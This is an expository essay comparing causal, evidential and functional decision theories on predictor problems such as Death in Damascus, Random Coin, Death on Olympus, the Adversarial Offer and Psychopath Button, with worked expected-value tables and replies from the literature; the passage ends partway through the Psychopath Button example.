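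An agent might come close to this position without setting the letter aside. In *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, Treutlein (2017) suggests that doubt about whether one is the predictor's simulation, an idea Neal applied to Newcomb's problem, makes our reasoning "more updateless". Suppose the researcher always shows the message to one simulation of the agent, and the simulation cares about the real agent's money. Suppose also that the agent thinks it equally likely to be any recipient in a given world, and gives more weight to worlds with more recipients. A simulation receives the message whether or not there is a scandal, so receiving it is much weaker evidence of one. If the agent is a refuser, its credence in a scandal is only 0.8%, and refusing has an expected cost of about $1.2 million. EDT then recommends refusing. But this agent still pays when it receives the termite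 letter. With a prior credence of 10%, its credence in termites is about 18% if it refuses and 5% if it pays, and a difference of 13 percentage points is worth far more than $1,000. If the agent gives no extra weight to worlds with more recipients, its credence in termites stays at 10% either way, and it refuses in this case too.

An evidentialist who wants to refuse every such letter therefore does better to choose policies in advance. But by the same rule, she would also have to refuse the $100 million demand when the virus is already running, and give Omega $100 after the coin has landed tails. Someone drawn to EDT because it uses all her evidence may be unwilling to accept those two results in order to solve the termite letter problem.

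## Death in Damascus: when every choice argues against itself

CDT gives steady advice in the problems described so far, even where its critics think the advice is bad. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two of the theory's founders, described a problem in which its advice is unstable. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel that night and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew they were to meet in Aleppo. The story resembles one in a 1933 play by Somerset Maugham, and *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces versions of it back to the ninth century.

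Gibbard and Harper then suppose that the man knows how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book with a time and a city for each person, and people die if and only if they are in the listed city at the listed time. The entries are made weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man would therefore take being in either city as strong evidence that his appointment is there.

In Levinstein and Soares's version of the problem, the agent values her life at $1,000 and can flee to Aleppo for $1. Death is a perfect predictor who chose his city yesterday and cannot change it.

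| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

Her choice has no effect on where Death goes, so CDT uses the same probabilities for both rows. But those probabilities depend on what she expects to do. Let p be her credence that she will stay. Since Death is never wrong, p is also her credence that he will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth 1,000(1 − p) dollars and fleeing is worth 1,000p − 1. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899, so she should flee. But once she leans towards fleeing and is only 40% sure that she will stay, staying is worth $600 and fleeing $399. Leaning towards either city makes the other look better, which philosophers call decision instability.

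Newcomb's problem does not have this effect on a CDT agent. As she becomes surer that she will take both boxes, she becomes surer that box B is empty, but taking both still looks $1,000 better. In Death in Damascus neither act dominates the other, so which one looks better depends on her credences about where Death is. This happens even if Death predicts imperfectly. If he is right with probability r, whether she stays or flees, an agent who is certain she will stay gives probability r to his being in Damascus, and she prefers to flee whenever r is above 0.5005.

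### Deliberating until nothing changes

According to Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, the problem can send some decision theories into an infinite loop. The best-known way out for causal theorists uses a model of deliberation that the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1990. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, describes it as a cycle of steps:

1. Calculate the expected utility of each act from your current credences.
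2. Raise your credence that you will do whichever act now looks best.
3. Adjust your credences about the world to match.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

The agent takes the second step because she thinks of herself as someone who maximises expected utility, so if fleeing looks better, she has a reason to think she will flee. She shouldn't become certain of it at once, though, because she may not have finished deliberating. She takes the third step because what she is likely to do is evidence about where Death is.

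To illustrate the cycle, suppose she starts 90% sure that she will stay. Each round, she changes her credence in staying by the difference between the two values, in dollars, divided by 4,000. The first difference is −799, so her credence falls by about 20 percentage points. Later falls are smaller.

| Credence in staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100 | $899 |
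| 70% | $300 | $699 |
| 60% | $400 | $599 |
| 55% | $450 | $549 |
| 50.05% (resting point) | $499.50 | $499.50 |

Her deliberation settles where the two acts are equally good, which is when 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000p − 1, so 2,000p = 1,001 and p = 0.5005. If the journey were free, it would settle at exactly 50%. The fare makes her slightly more confident that she will stay, because she has to think Death a little more likely to be in Damascus before she will pay to leave.

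Larger adjustments can keep her from settling. If she divided by 1,000 instead of 4,000, she would swing between 90% and 10.1% for ever. Armendt notes that deliberation in separate jumps may need damping to settle, whereas deliberation that moves smoothly towards the better act is sure to settle in this problem. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, uses a theorem about continuous functions to show that at least one resting point exists in a wider class of problems, provided that the agent's updating rule is continuous and there are finitely many acts and situations.

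### What to believe and what to do

The resting point determines how confident the agent should be that she will stay, but not whether she should stay. The two main defenders of this approach, James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, disagree about that.

Joyce holds that an agent should not act on an evaluation that omits relevant, freely available evidence. At 90%, the agent's calculation in favour of fleeing is such evidence, because it suggests that she will flee and that Death will be in Aleppo. Setting off would therefore be premature. At the resting point, she has taken into account all the evidence her deliberation provides, and she rates both cities equally. Joyce concludes that she may go to either and should simply pick one.

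Arntzenius thinks a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, but a CDT agent who firmly decides on either city regrets it as soon as she takes her decision into account. His remedy is a "mixed decision", which in game theory usually means leaving the choice to a chance device with fixed odds. He doubts that people have such a device in their heads, and adds that anyone who did would face a different decision problem, with one act for each setting of the device. He tentatively suggests that making a mixed decision is just ending deliberation with certain credences about what one will do. On this view decision theory assesses those credences rather than acts, which he admits is odd.

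Levinstein and Soares find this unattractive because they want a decision theory to guide action. It is also a poor fit for an idealised decision procedure, which has to return a single act, whereas Joyce's version returns two and allows either. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, raises a different objection to Arntzenius's proposal, that in many of these problems it relies on a wrong way of calculating expected utilities. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's version.

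Neither version gets rid of regret for long. When the agent sees herself on the road to Aleppo, she learns which city she has picked and is again sure she would have lived in the other. Armendt and Joyce accept this as unavoidable, since she would regret staying too.

Schwarz questions whether an agent should always deliberate to the resting point. Suppose Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but his sister will kill anyone who ends up undecided. An agent who settles on either city has a 40% chance of living, while one who deliberates until she is undecided has none. Schwarz wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and he thinks they should also cover problems where no act looks best once you have decided on it. Joyce's rule could exempt this case, since gathering the evidence now puts the agent at risk. But it would still have to specify which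 city to choose and when to stop deliberating.

### The predictable coin

To see what a deliberating CDT agent would actually do, Levinstein and Soares let her toss a mental coin, with any bias she likes, and act on the result. She can detect no pattern in the tosses beyond how often each side comes up, but Death can foresee every one. If he could not, he would no longer be a perfect predictor. (They discuss separately what happens when she can buy a coin that he cannot predict.)

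She will want a coin weighted so that she stays 50.05% of the time, because that is the only weighting that gives her no reason to switch. If she stayed 60% of the time, Death would be in Damascus with a probability of 60%. Fleeing would then be worth $599 and staying $400, so she would wish she had chosen a different coin. (A note in the manuscript has this backwards, with staying as the better option.)

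If 10,000 agents reason like this, about 5,005 stay and die and about 4,995 pay $1 and die. Just before acting, each agent valued her choice at $499.50, although she knew she would end up with nothing or lose $1. The high figure comes from the two cells of the table where she and Death are in different cities. CDT gives those cells almost half the weight because she doesn't know where Death is, even though she is certain he will be wherever she goes. Soares and Fallenstein made the same complaint about CDT in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy.

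In its 2017 announcement of the paper, MIRI went further and said that a CDT agent would happily give up "arbitrary amounts of utility" to flee. That overstates the loss for a deliberating agent. If the fare is c dollars, her deliberation settles on a probability of staying of p = (1,000 + c)/2,000, so a higher fare makes her flee less often. At $500 she flees a quarter of the time and loses $125 on average, the largest average loss at any fare. At $900 she flees 5% of the time and loses $45 on average. At $1,000 or more she never flees. The loss can grow without limit only if the value she places on her life does too.

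### EDT and FDT both stay

An EDT agent can settle on staying in Damascus. If she stays, Death is there and she gets $0, whereas if she flees, he is in Aleppo and she gets −$1. Being sure that she will stay does not change this comparison. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) reaches the same answer in a formal model, where an agent who cannot escape Death may as well save the cost of the journey.

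An FDT agent gets the same two figures. Death's forecast depends on her algorithm's output, so he would be waiting in whichever city she chose, and fleeing would only add the fare. Without the fare, EDT and FDT would be indifferent between the cities, as would a CDT agent who had reached the resting point, so the theories disagree only about whether to spend the dollar.

EDT and FDT do not always recommend staying. Suppose Death is right 99% of the time about people who stay and 98% of the time about people who flee. Then EDT values staying at $10 and fleeing at $19, and recommends fleeing. FDT also recommends fleeing if those rates would hold whatever the agent's algorithm returned. The deliberating CDT agent's chance of fleeing rises only from 49.95% to about 50.5%, although she is now twice as likely to survive if she flees as if she stays.

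The case therefore counts against CDT, but it gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT. MIRI opens its announcement by saying that FDT gains more utility than all earlier theories in every case the paper considers, but FDT only ties with EDT here. Later in the same post, MIRI accurately says that EDT succeeds in Death in Damascus and its variants and fails in the termite letter problem. Levinstein and Soares say that EDT gets the unstable problems right for the wrong reason, but they need the termite letter problem to show that the reason is wrong.

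EDT's advice is less settled if its defenders rely on the tickle defence. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) examines Simon Huttegger's model, in which an agent learns more about herself as she deliberates, so that her act gradually stops being evidence about the predictor. In Newcomb's problem, such an EDT agent always ends up taking both boxes, as CDT recommends. Khan asks whether she would also come to agree with CDT in a version of Death in Damascus where survival is worth 10 and fleeing lowers the payoff by 1.

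The answer depends on how the evidence fades. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 1% that Death is in Aleppo if she stays and 99% that he is there if she flees. If the two credences approach each other at the same rate, they meet at 50%. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she stays. If the first credence stays put and the second falls all the way to 1%, she ends up almost sure that Death is in Damascus, and she flees. To match Joyce's agent, she would have to follow one very particular route and arrive at the right degree of indecision. (Khan puts the matching probability of fleeing at 0.474, but her payoffs give about 0.45.)

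Khan finds the equal-rate version more plausible, and it preserves EDT's original advice. But it also leaves the agent certain that she will stay, while she gives even odds that Death is in Aleppo. That makes sense only if she knows everything about herself that Death used to predict her choice. If he knows more about her than she does, as a nearly perfect predictor presumably would, her act is still evidence of where he is, and the simple calculation still applies.

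### Causal theorists who accept the instability

Gibbard and Harper thought CDT was right to find neither choice stable, because the situation itself is unstable. Armendt defends a version of this view, comparing the theory to an adviser whose advice changes as new information comes in. Each recommendation is correct for the beliefs the agent has when she receives it, and a later one does not show that an earlier one was mistaken. If she has to act while she is still 90% sure of staying, she should flee, but if she has time to reach the resting point, she should break the tie however she likes. Since finding the exact resting point can be hard, and thinking takes time, he recommends that anyone who recognises this kind of problem "just pick".

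This defence makes CDT consistent, but it also makes the agent's act depend on where she happens to stop. Someone who always stops at 90% confidence in staying will always flee, so her confidence is badly misplaced, and Death will have foreseen the flight. Neal discusses a proposal by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells that a decision theory should use only quantities to which the agent has "stable access". The causal expected utilities in Damascus fail that test because they change as she prepares to act on them. Neal finds the same instability in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent also bets on whether the predictor was right. When she leans towards taking one box, it starts to look better to take both and bet that the predictor was wrong.

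Giving up instability may have other drawbacks. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* connects instability with a general principle of rational choice. Roughly, if one act is at least as rational as another whether we suppose that something is true or suppose that it is false, then it is at least as rational without either supposition. Two-boxers reason this way when they consider a full box and an empty one in turn.

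Other theorists have looked to risk aversion. Spencer and Wells devised a problem called the Frustrater, in which an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope holding $40. If a reliable predictor expected her to take one of the boxes, the other holds $100. If he expected her to take the envelope, each box holds $50. The boxes always hold $100 in total, so at least one has an expected value of $50 or more, and standard CDT never recommends the envelope. Many people would still take it. Solomon suggests they are being cautious, and shows that a causal theory can allow for this by giving less weight to the better outcomes. For an agent who thinks it 50% likely that the predictor expected the envelope and 25% likely for each box, one such weighting values each box at $31.25, so she takes the envelope.

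The same weighting does not help the agent in Damascus, because neither city is safe. It squares the probability of the better outcome, so staying is worth 1,000(1 − p)² and fleeing is worth 1,000p² − 1. These are equal when p is 0.5005, as before. Both cities are now worth less to her, about $249.50 each, but she flees just as often. Solomon does not claim that the weighting helps here. He favours the deliberational approach and regards pure decision instability as an open problem.

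According to *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, Joyce's theory is already a partial version of FDT, and adding an intermediate step with no causal consequences completes it. Like an FDT agent, Joyce's agent treats her own reasoning as information about where Death is. But she then holds his location fixed while she compares the cities, whereas an FDT agent lets it vary with her own conclusion.

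### Is paying the dollar a mistake?

A causal theorist might blame the waste on the mental coin. Joyce's theory permits the agent to flee but doesn't require it, so if she can't toss a coin, she could make a habit of staying whenever two acts are tied. Levinstein and Soares point out in a note that CDT still allows her to pay in that case.

The habit is also harder to adopt than it sounds. If she knows that she always stays when the acts are tied, reaching the tie makes her certain that she will stay. Death must then be in Damascus, so fleeing is worth $999 and the acts are no longer tied. The habit works only if she stops updating her beliefs at the right moment or doesn't know that she has it. And if her credence of 50.05% is accurate, in the sense that agents with that credence stay 50.05% of the time, then 49.95% of them pay, with or without a coin. The coin explains how they come to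 pay, but the 49.95% comes from the resting point. Arntzenius avoids the charge only because he recommends no act.

Whether the payment is a mistake depends partly on which people one compares, as in Newcomb's problem. Suppose Death is 99% accurate, and 1,000 people stay in Damascus while 1,000 flee to Aleppo. Ten people in each group survive, but the second group has spent $1,000 on fares, so the overall comparison favours staying by $1 a head. Lewis answered the argument from wealth by comparing only people who faced the same box contents. The equivalent here is to compare only people whose appointment was in the same city. Everyone who fled an appointment in Damascus lived, and so did everyone who stayed when the appointment was in Aleppo, so this comparison favours neither act.

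That makes paying a mistake, and it is easier to show than any mistake in two-boxing. A two-boxer gains $1,000 whatever is in the box, whereas the agent who flees can say only that she would have lived if she had stayed, and she knew before she left that she would say something similar in either city. CDT doesn't require her to pay, so the objection to Joyce's version is that it permits a pointless expense. This is a minor fault if the fare is $1, but a $500 fare is an eighth of what she thinks her life is worth.

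## Buying a coin and climbing Olympus: two harder versions

The agent in Damascus wastes her dollar only if she settles on fleeing, which CDT never requires. In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed changed the story so that CDT forbids her to spend a dollar that would give her an even chance of living. *Cheating Death in Damascus* retells his case under the name Random Coin. Death has again chosen his city in advance, and the journey to Aleppo is now free. A man offers to sell the agent a fair coin for $1 and let the toss decide where she goes. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin, but not how it will land. If she doesn't buy it, he predicts her city perfectly.

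If 1,000 people buy the coin and 1,000 choose a city for themselves, about 500 of the buyers live and everyone else dies. The agent values her life at $1,000, so the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. CDT, EDT and FDT all give that figure, because a fair toss gives her an even chance of avoiding Death wherever he is, but they value the cities differently. In the table, p is her credence that Death is in Damascus.

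| | Value under CDT | Value under EDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000(1 − p) | 0 |
| Go to Aleppo | 1,000p | 0 |
| Buy the coin | 499 | 499 |

CDT's values for the two cities always add up to $1,000, so at least one city is worth $500 or more, and buying the coin can't be the best act at any price above zero. EDT and FDT recommend paying up to $500 for it.

The theories agree on the odds and the price but disagree about whether the agent should compare the coin with $500 or with nothing. As before, CDT reaches $500 by counting outcomes in which she and Death are in different cities, although she knows that he will be in whichever city she chooses. EDT and FDT exclude those outcomes. EDT can recommend the coin even if Death is sometimes wrong. If he is right with probability r about people who choose a city, EDT values each city at 1,000(1 − r) dollars and recommends the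 coin whenever r is above 0.501.

### Whether Death can foresee how she breaks a tie

*On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018), an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, defends CDT by asking how Death could predict so well. An agent who deliberates as Joyce describes ends up evenly balanced between the cities and has to break the tie somehow. Lu argues that if she can do that at random, she doesn't need to buy the man's coin, since she could toss the one she was going to pay him with. This reply doesn't work in Random Coin, because Death can foresee where she will go if she uses any method except the man's coin, including tossing her own.

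Lu doubts that this makes sense. Death might fit statistical models to the agent's past behaviour, but she has never been in this situation before, so her past is a poor guide. Or he might simulate her reasoning, but Lu thinks this would take him only as far as the tie, because what she does next looks random even to her. But a process can look random to the agent and still be predictable to somebody who knows how it works. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, give the example of a deterministic computer program. Anyone with its source code can predict it perfectly, including how it breaks ties, which it might do alphabetically.

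Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death* takes the four possibilities one at a time. With a $1 fee and a life worth $1,000, his average scores are these:

| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | $500 | $499 |
| The coin only | $500 | $0 |
| The tie-break only | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

Schwarz concludes that CDT does better in two of the four. But in his scoring, only the CDT agent profits from an unpredictable tie-break. If an EDT agent could also leave the choice to some process in her head that Death can't foresee, she would value that at $500 and do it.

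In Ahmed's case, where Death foresees only the tie-break, Schwarz denies that CDT tells the agent to stay undecided. Staying undecided would mean certain death, so every act looks better. But whichever act she decides on, another then looks better. If she is sure she will go to Aleppo, Damascus looks better. If she is sure she will buy the coin, Death has had to guess, so walking straight to either city seems to offer the same chance of survival for a dollar less. Schwarz suggests that decision theory may give no answer here, or that it needs a further rule for ranking unstable states. His rule would favour deciding on the coin. It scores each state on the assumption that the agent is in it, which gives $499 for the coin and $0 for either city. These are the values EDT assigns, so the rule relies on EDT to settle a case that CDT leaves unsettled.

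He also considers a harsher version, in which the agent loses her arms if she uses the coin. EDT still recommends using it if losing her arms is less than half as bad as dying. An agent about to use the coin might well be tempted to take the same chance without it and keep her arms, but if she is the sort of person who acts on that temptation, Death will have foreseen that as well.

Some philosophers reject the prediction itself. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, reports the suggestion that deliberators should regard their acts as evidentially independent of the past. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a 2018 collection, Gallow describes Reuben Stern's related view that you are unpredictable to the extent that the norms of practical rationality apply to you. If the agent in Damascus believed that, EDT would assign the cities the same values as CDT and would also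 recommend refusing the coin. She would have to think of herself as an exception to Death's record, which is hard for a person and harder for a program whose code he has read. Gallow adds that predictability makes a difference only to EDT. CDT would recommend refusing the coin even to an agent who was certain that Death could predict her, and denying that he can predict her does not justify that recommendation.

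### Picking a city, and choosing to pick

James Joyce replied to Ahmed in the same collection. Gallow explains the reply with an example in which an evil genius has poisoned whichever of two vials she expects you to drink. Her predictions are right 60% of the time. You can pay a very small sum to let a coin toss decide. As in Damascus, Joyce thinks you should deliberate until you reach the resting point and then pick, which in his sense means ignoring differences in utility. Reaching for the vial on the left gives you evidence that it holds the poison, but you don't reconsider, because you have stopped deliberating.

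Joyce thinks that people who want to pay for the coin are confusing two decisions. In Ahmed's case, the agent chooses among Damascus, Aleppo and the coin. In the other decision, she first chooses between using the coin and picking a city herself later. CDT then recommends the coin, because it treats her later pick like any other future event, and she expects Death to have foreseen it. Picking later is therefore worth nothing, while the coin is worth $499. If all three acts are open to her at once, CDT values at least one city at $500 or more, so it recommends against paying $1 for the coin.

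Gallow, who calls himself a lapsed causal decision theorist, can't see why this difference should matter. In both decisions, her deliberation ends with a pick still to be made, and that pick tends to lead to her death. Under Joyce's theory, she is permitted to pick between the cities but must never put herself in a position where she will have to.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, sketches a way for causal theorists to recommend the coin. If deliberation ends in a tie, the agent can't avoid using some tie-breaker, so her real options are to use a predictable one of her own or pay $1 for an unpredictable one. The unpredictable one is less likely to take her to Death's city, so CDT recommends buying it. This gets the right answer with little change to the theory. But someone who adopts it has to explain why staying in Damascus isn't one of the agent's options, since she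 could plainly do it.

Greene thinks the answer depends on whether we are testing decision theories or acts. A good theory recommends buying the coin if we judge theories by how their followers fare. But if we judge acts by their effects, it is less clear that buying is right, because going to Damascus after a coin toss has the same effects as going there without one, apart from the lost dollar.

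### Whether the coin's appeal is evidential

A causal theorist can also accept that buying the coin is attractive and try to explain the attraction away. Lu does this with two penalty kicks in which the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties and the striker has a gadget that will randomise the direction of her shot but leave a small scar on her hand. In the first, the keeper watches her movements as she runs up. She should use the gadget, as CDT recommends, because it makes the information he is about to rely on less useful. In the second, he makes his prediction when she steps onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks she should not use the gadget in this case, because it would only scar her hand. On this account, people want to buy the coin because they imagine that Death is still watching.

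That may well be how some people come to want the coin, but the second kick won't persuade anyone who wasn't already persuaded. If the keeper saves 99% of shots with his eyes shut, strikers score half the time when they press the button and once in a hundred shots when they don't. Even a coach who followed CDT would want the striker to press it. To him, her choice of direction is just another event, which the keeper has very probably foreseen.

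Solomon argues that an agent should be indifferent even to a free coin. Wherever she goes, her chance of dying is either 0 or 1, depending on where Death already is. The coin makes that chance one half, which is better for her if Death is in the city she would have gone to and worse if he isn't. Solomon thinks these two cases are equally likely, and gives her a credence of 0.5 in dying, conditional on going to Aleppo. But Death is almost never wrong, so conditional on going to Aleppo she is almost certain to die. 0.5 is her credence before she takes her own choice into account, so the argument assumes CDT's method of calculation.

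Lewis's answer to the argument from wealth is available here too. Among people whose appointment is in Damascus, buying the coin does a dollar worse than the average of staying and leaving. But if Death predicts perfectly, nobody chooses to leave while he is waiting there, so that average includes a group with no members.

### Death on Olympus

Levinstein and Soares concede in a note that some version of CDT might recommend buying the coin. Death on Olympus is their attempt at a case that every standard version gets wrong. The agent may stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she avoids Death, she lives for ever, which she values at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she talks to the gods, which she values at $1,501. After subtracting the price of the climb, dying on Olympus is worth $500 to her and surviving there is worth −$1.

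| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than both staying and going to Aleppo. CDT therefore rules out climbing, and the agent chooses one of the cities, where Death meets her and she gets nothing. An agent who follows EDT or FDT compares the outcomes in which Death meets her, so she climbs, dies and ends up with $500.

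Causal theorists' disagreements about resting points, picking and mixed decisions don't matter here, because they arise when the ranking of acts depends on the agent's credences. In this table, both cities rank above the mountain whatever her credences are. Every mixture of the two cities also beats climbing, so letting her toss a mental coin changes nothing. To recommend climbing, a causal theorist would have to give up the main argument for taking both of Newcomb's boxes, which is the principle that one shouldn't choose a dominated act when one's choice has no effect on the state of the world.

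A causal theorist has to concede less in Random Coin. Buying the coin is better than staying in Damascus if Death is there, and better than going to Aleppo if he is there, so neither city dominates it. A causal theorist could therefore find some reason to buy the coin and still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

Levinstein and Soares know of one possible exception to their claim, the theory Wolfgang Spohn defended in a 2012 paper arguing that causal decision theorists should one-box. Spohn's models include the causes of the agent's act, such as her beliefs, desires and intentions, and he thinks a causal theorist who uses these models can justify taking one box. Levinstein and Soares call this a "very non-standard version" of CDT. It keeps the name and the causal vocabulary but drops two-boxing, the verdict that most causal theorists care about.

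### Newcomb's problem with a mountain

Most causal theorists will reply that this is Newcomb's problem again. If we leave Aleppo out of the table, climbing corresponds to taking one box, staying in Damascus to taking both, and Death's being on Olympus to the million's being in the box. The good state obtains only for people whom the predictor expected to choose the dominated act. Someone who meets Death on the mountain gets $500 but would have got $1,000 in either city. Someone who meets him in Damascus gets nothing but would have lost $1 on the mountain. Schwarz calls it standard lore that irrational agents do better in some situations, and a two-boxer can say that this is one of them.

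Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that knowing in advance how a choice will turn out raises no new problems for CDT, and that some of the supposed new problems are old ones in another form. Olympus fits that description, because the agent's certainty that she will die is like the certainty of a two-boxer facing a perfect predictor, who knows that she will leave with $1,000.

The one real difference is that an agent who goes to either city will regret it, while a two-boxer won't regret her choice. But regret gives the agent no causal reason to climb Olympus. On the mountain she would be sure that Death was there too, and would wish she were in a city.

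Levinstein and Soares accept that Newcomb's problem can't settle the debate, because people's intuitions about it are so divided, and they expect Olympus to produce a clearer verdict. Perhaps it does for some readers, but nothing in the table explains why it should. A convinced two-boxer can refuse to climb without giving up anything she hadn't already given up by taking both boxes. Death even has to be a more accurate predictor for EDT to recommend climbing than Newcomb's predictor has to be for it to recommend one-boxing. If Death is right with probability r about everyone, EDT values climbing at 501r − 1 dollars and each city at 1,000(1 − r), so it recommends the climb only when r is above about 0.67.

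### Selling boxes to a causal theorist

In Newcomb's problem, the two-boxer still leaves with at least $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which a CDT agent chooses to lose money she could have kept. Their Adversarial Offer resembles Death in Damascus but involves a purchase. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

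The box the buyer takes therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average. She pays $1 for it and loses an average of 25 cents. EDT recommends keeping the dollar, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think FDT and Spohn's theory do too.

CDT uses the buyer's credences about what is already in the boxes. Suppose she assigns probability p₀ to the seller having forecast no purchase, p₁ to a forecast of box 1 and p₂ to a forecast of box 2. Box 1 then contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing $3. The expected value of that box is at least $1.50, so CDT recommends buying it for $1. After buying it, she agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

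Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding an earlier choice. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind herself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. If she follows CDT, she knows she will buy a box, and because on Monday she is predicting that purchase rather than making it, she expects to lose 25 cents by it. So she pays the 20 cents, though she could have turned down both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many of them accept expected utility theory partly because agents who violate it are open to such deals.

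Jack Spencer's Two Rooms (2021) has the same structure. An agent can collect $35 in one room or enter another and face the Frustrater, where an envelope holds $40 and a predictor has filled two boxes so that whichever one she takes is likely to hold little. Solomon explains that a standard CDT agent expects to take a box if she enters. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and his mistakes are evenly spread, that box is worth $7.50 on average. She therefore takes the $35, although she could have taken the $40 envelope in the other room. Solomon's risk-averse agent may take the envelope and so avoid the loss, but Solomon doubts that risk aversion can help causal theorists who think it irrational.

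### Replies to the sellers

The obvious reply is to be unpredictable, but the buyer would have to be completely unpredictable, because the seller can profit from even a slight edge. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. CDT then values one of them at $1.05 or more, while the box the buyer chooses holds about 95 cents on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

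Tossing a coin the seller can't predict would help the buyer, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing one to buying the box that looks better. The seller can also discourage tossing if she can see it and will then empty both boxes. Tossing would then cause a loss, so CDT recommends choosing a box without a coin.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT recommends buying a box. In his version, an act must still look best at the moment of choice, and no act here does. If the buyer has decided on box 1, box 2 looks better. If she has decided to buy nothing, the seller has probably filled both boxes, so either looks worth buying. She should stay undecided, and if the seller can't foresee how that will end, she makes a profit on average and does better than the EDT agent, who buys nothing. If the seller can foresee it, Schwarz thinks buying nothing is intuitively best,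 though he could understand someone who said that rationality doesn't settle the matter. This is a fair reply to the charge that CDT tells people to throw money away, but it leaves the theory without an answer for a program that has to act after the seller has read its code.

Schwarz finds a case of Dmitri Gallow's more troubling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the cycle. A reliable predictor has already predicted which box the agent will end up with and put nothing in it, $100 in the next and −$100 in the one after that. Suppose the agent has taken A. If she is going to swap, A probably holds −$100 and B nothing. If she is going to keep A, it probably holds nothing and B holds $100. Either way, B probably holds $100 more than A, so swapping would leave her $40 better off, and CDT recommends it. But if the predictor is infallible,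 an agent who swaps always pays $60 for an empty box. EDT agents keep their box and break even. Schwarz replies, as a two-boxer would, that the predictor has given EDT agents better boxes.

Others question what such losses prove. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, observes that almost any two theories will each do better than the other in some cases, and describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly concede that a problem could simply reward the followers of one theory. But they think a voluntary loss is worse, because anyone who can predict CDT agents has a reason to seek them out.

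CDT's advice also changes over time in Newcomb's problem, but causal theorists can defend that change because the agent loses her influence over the boxes once the predictor has examined her. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The only difference is that the purchase is a future choice on Monday and a present one on Tuesday.

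A causal theorist might say the buyer should follow on Tuesday whatever policy she would have bound herself to on Monday. She would then refuse both offers. But this doesn't help with the original offer, which involves only one decision, and it can make irrelevant choices matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent who, the day before Newcomb's predictor scans her brain, decides whether to eat a peppermint. On one reading of the proposal, she should take one box, because the peppermint decision gives her a moment before the scan from which to judge her policies. If nobody had offered her a peppermint, she should take two.

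They see more promise in letting the buyer have several sets of credences at once and judge each act by the set that makes it look worst. On one set box 1 is probably empty, and on another box 2 is, so she buys neither. Bradley has argued that an agent with imprecise credences may turn down both of two complementary bets, although on the usual view she should always accept one of them. The buyer still takes both of Newcomb's boxes, because two-boxing is $1,000 better on every set. The same rule would have her buy the coin in Damascus, if she takes seriously both the possibility that Death is there and the possibility that he is in Aleppo. Each city is then worth nothing at worst, and the coin is worth $499 in any case. She would still refuse to climb Olympus, where the worst outcome is −$1.

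## Psychopath Button and Murder Lesion: when the act reveals the agent

An agent's choice can also be evidence about what she is like, even if no one has predicted it. Egan (2005) describes two such problems in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*. In Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Egan reports that nearly everyone thinks pressing it would be irrational for Paul.

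Suppose Paul values a world without psychopaths at 10, his own death at −90 and the world as it is at 0. He thinks that 90% of the people who would press the button are psychopaths, compared with 1% of those who wouldn't, and he starts out 2% confident that he will press it. His credence that he is a psychopath is then just under 3%.

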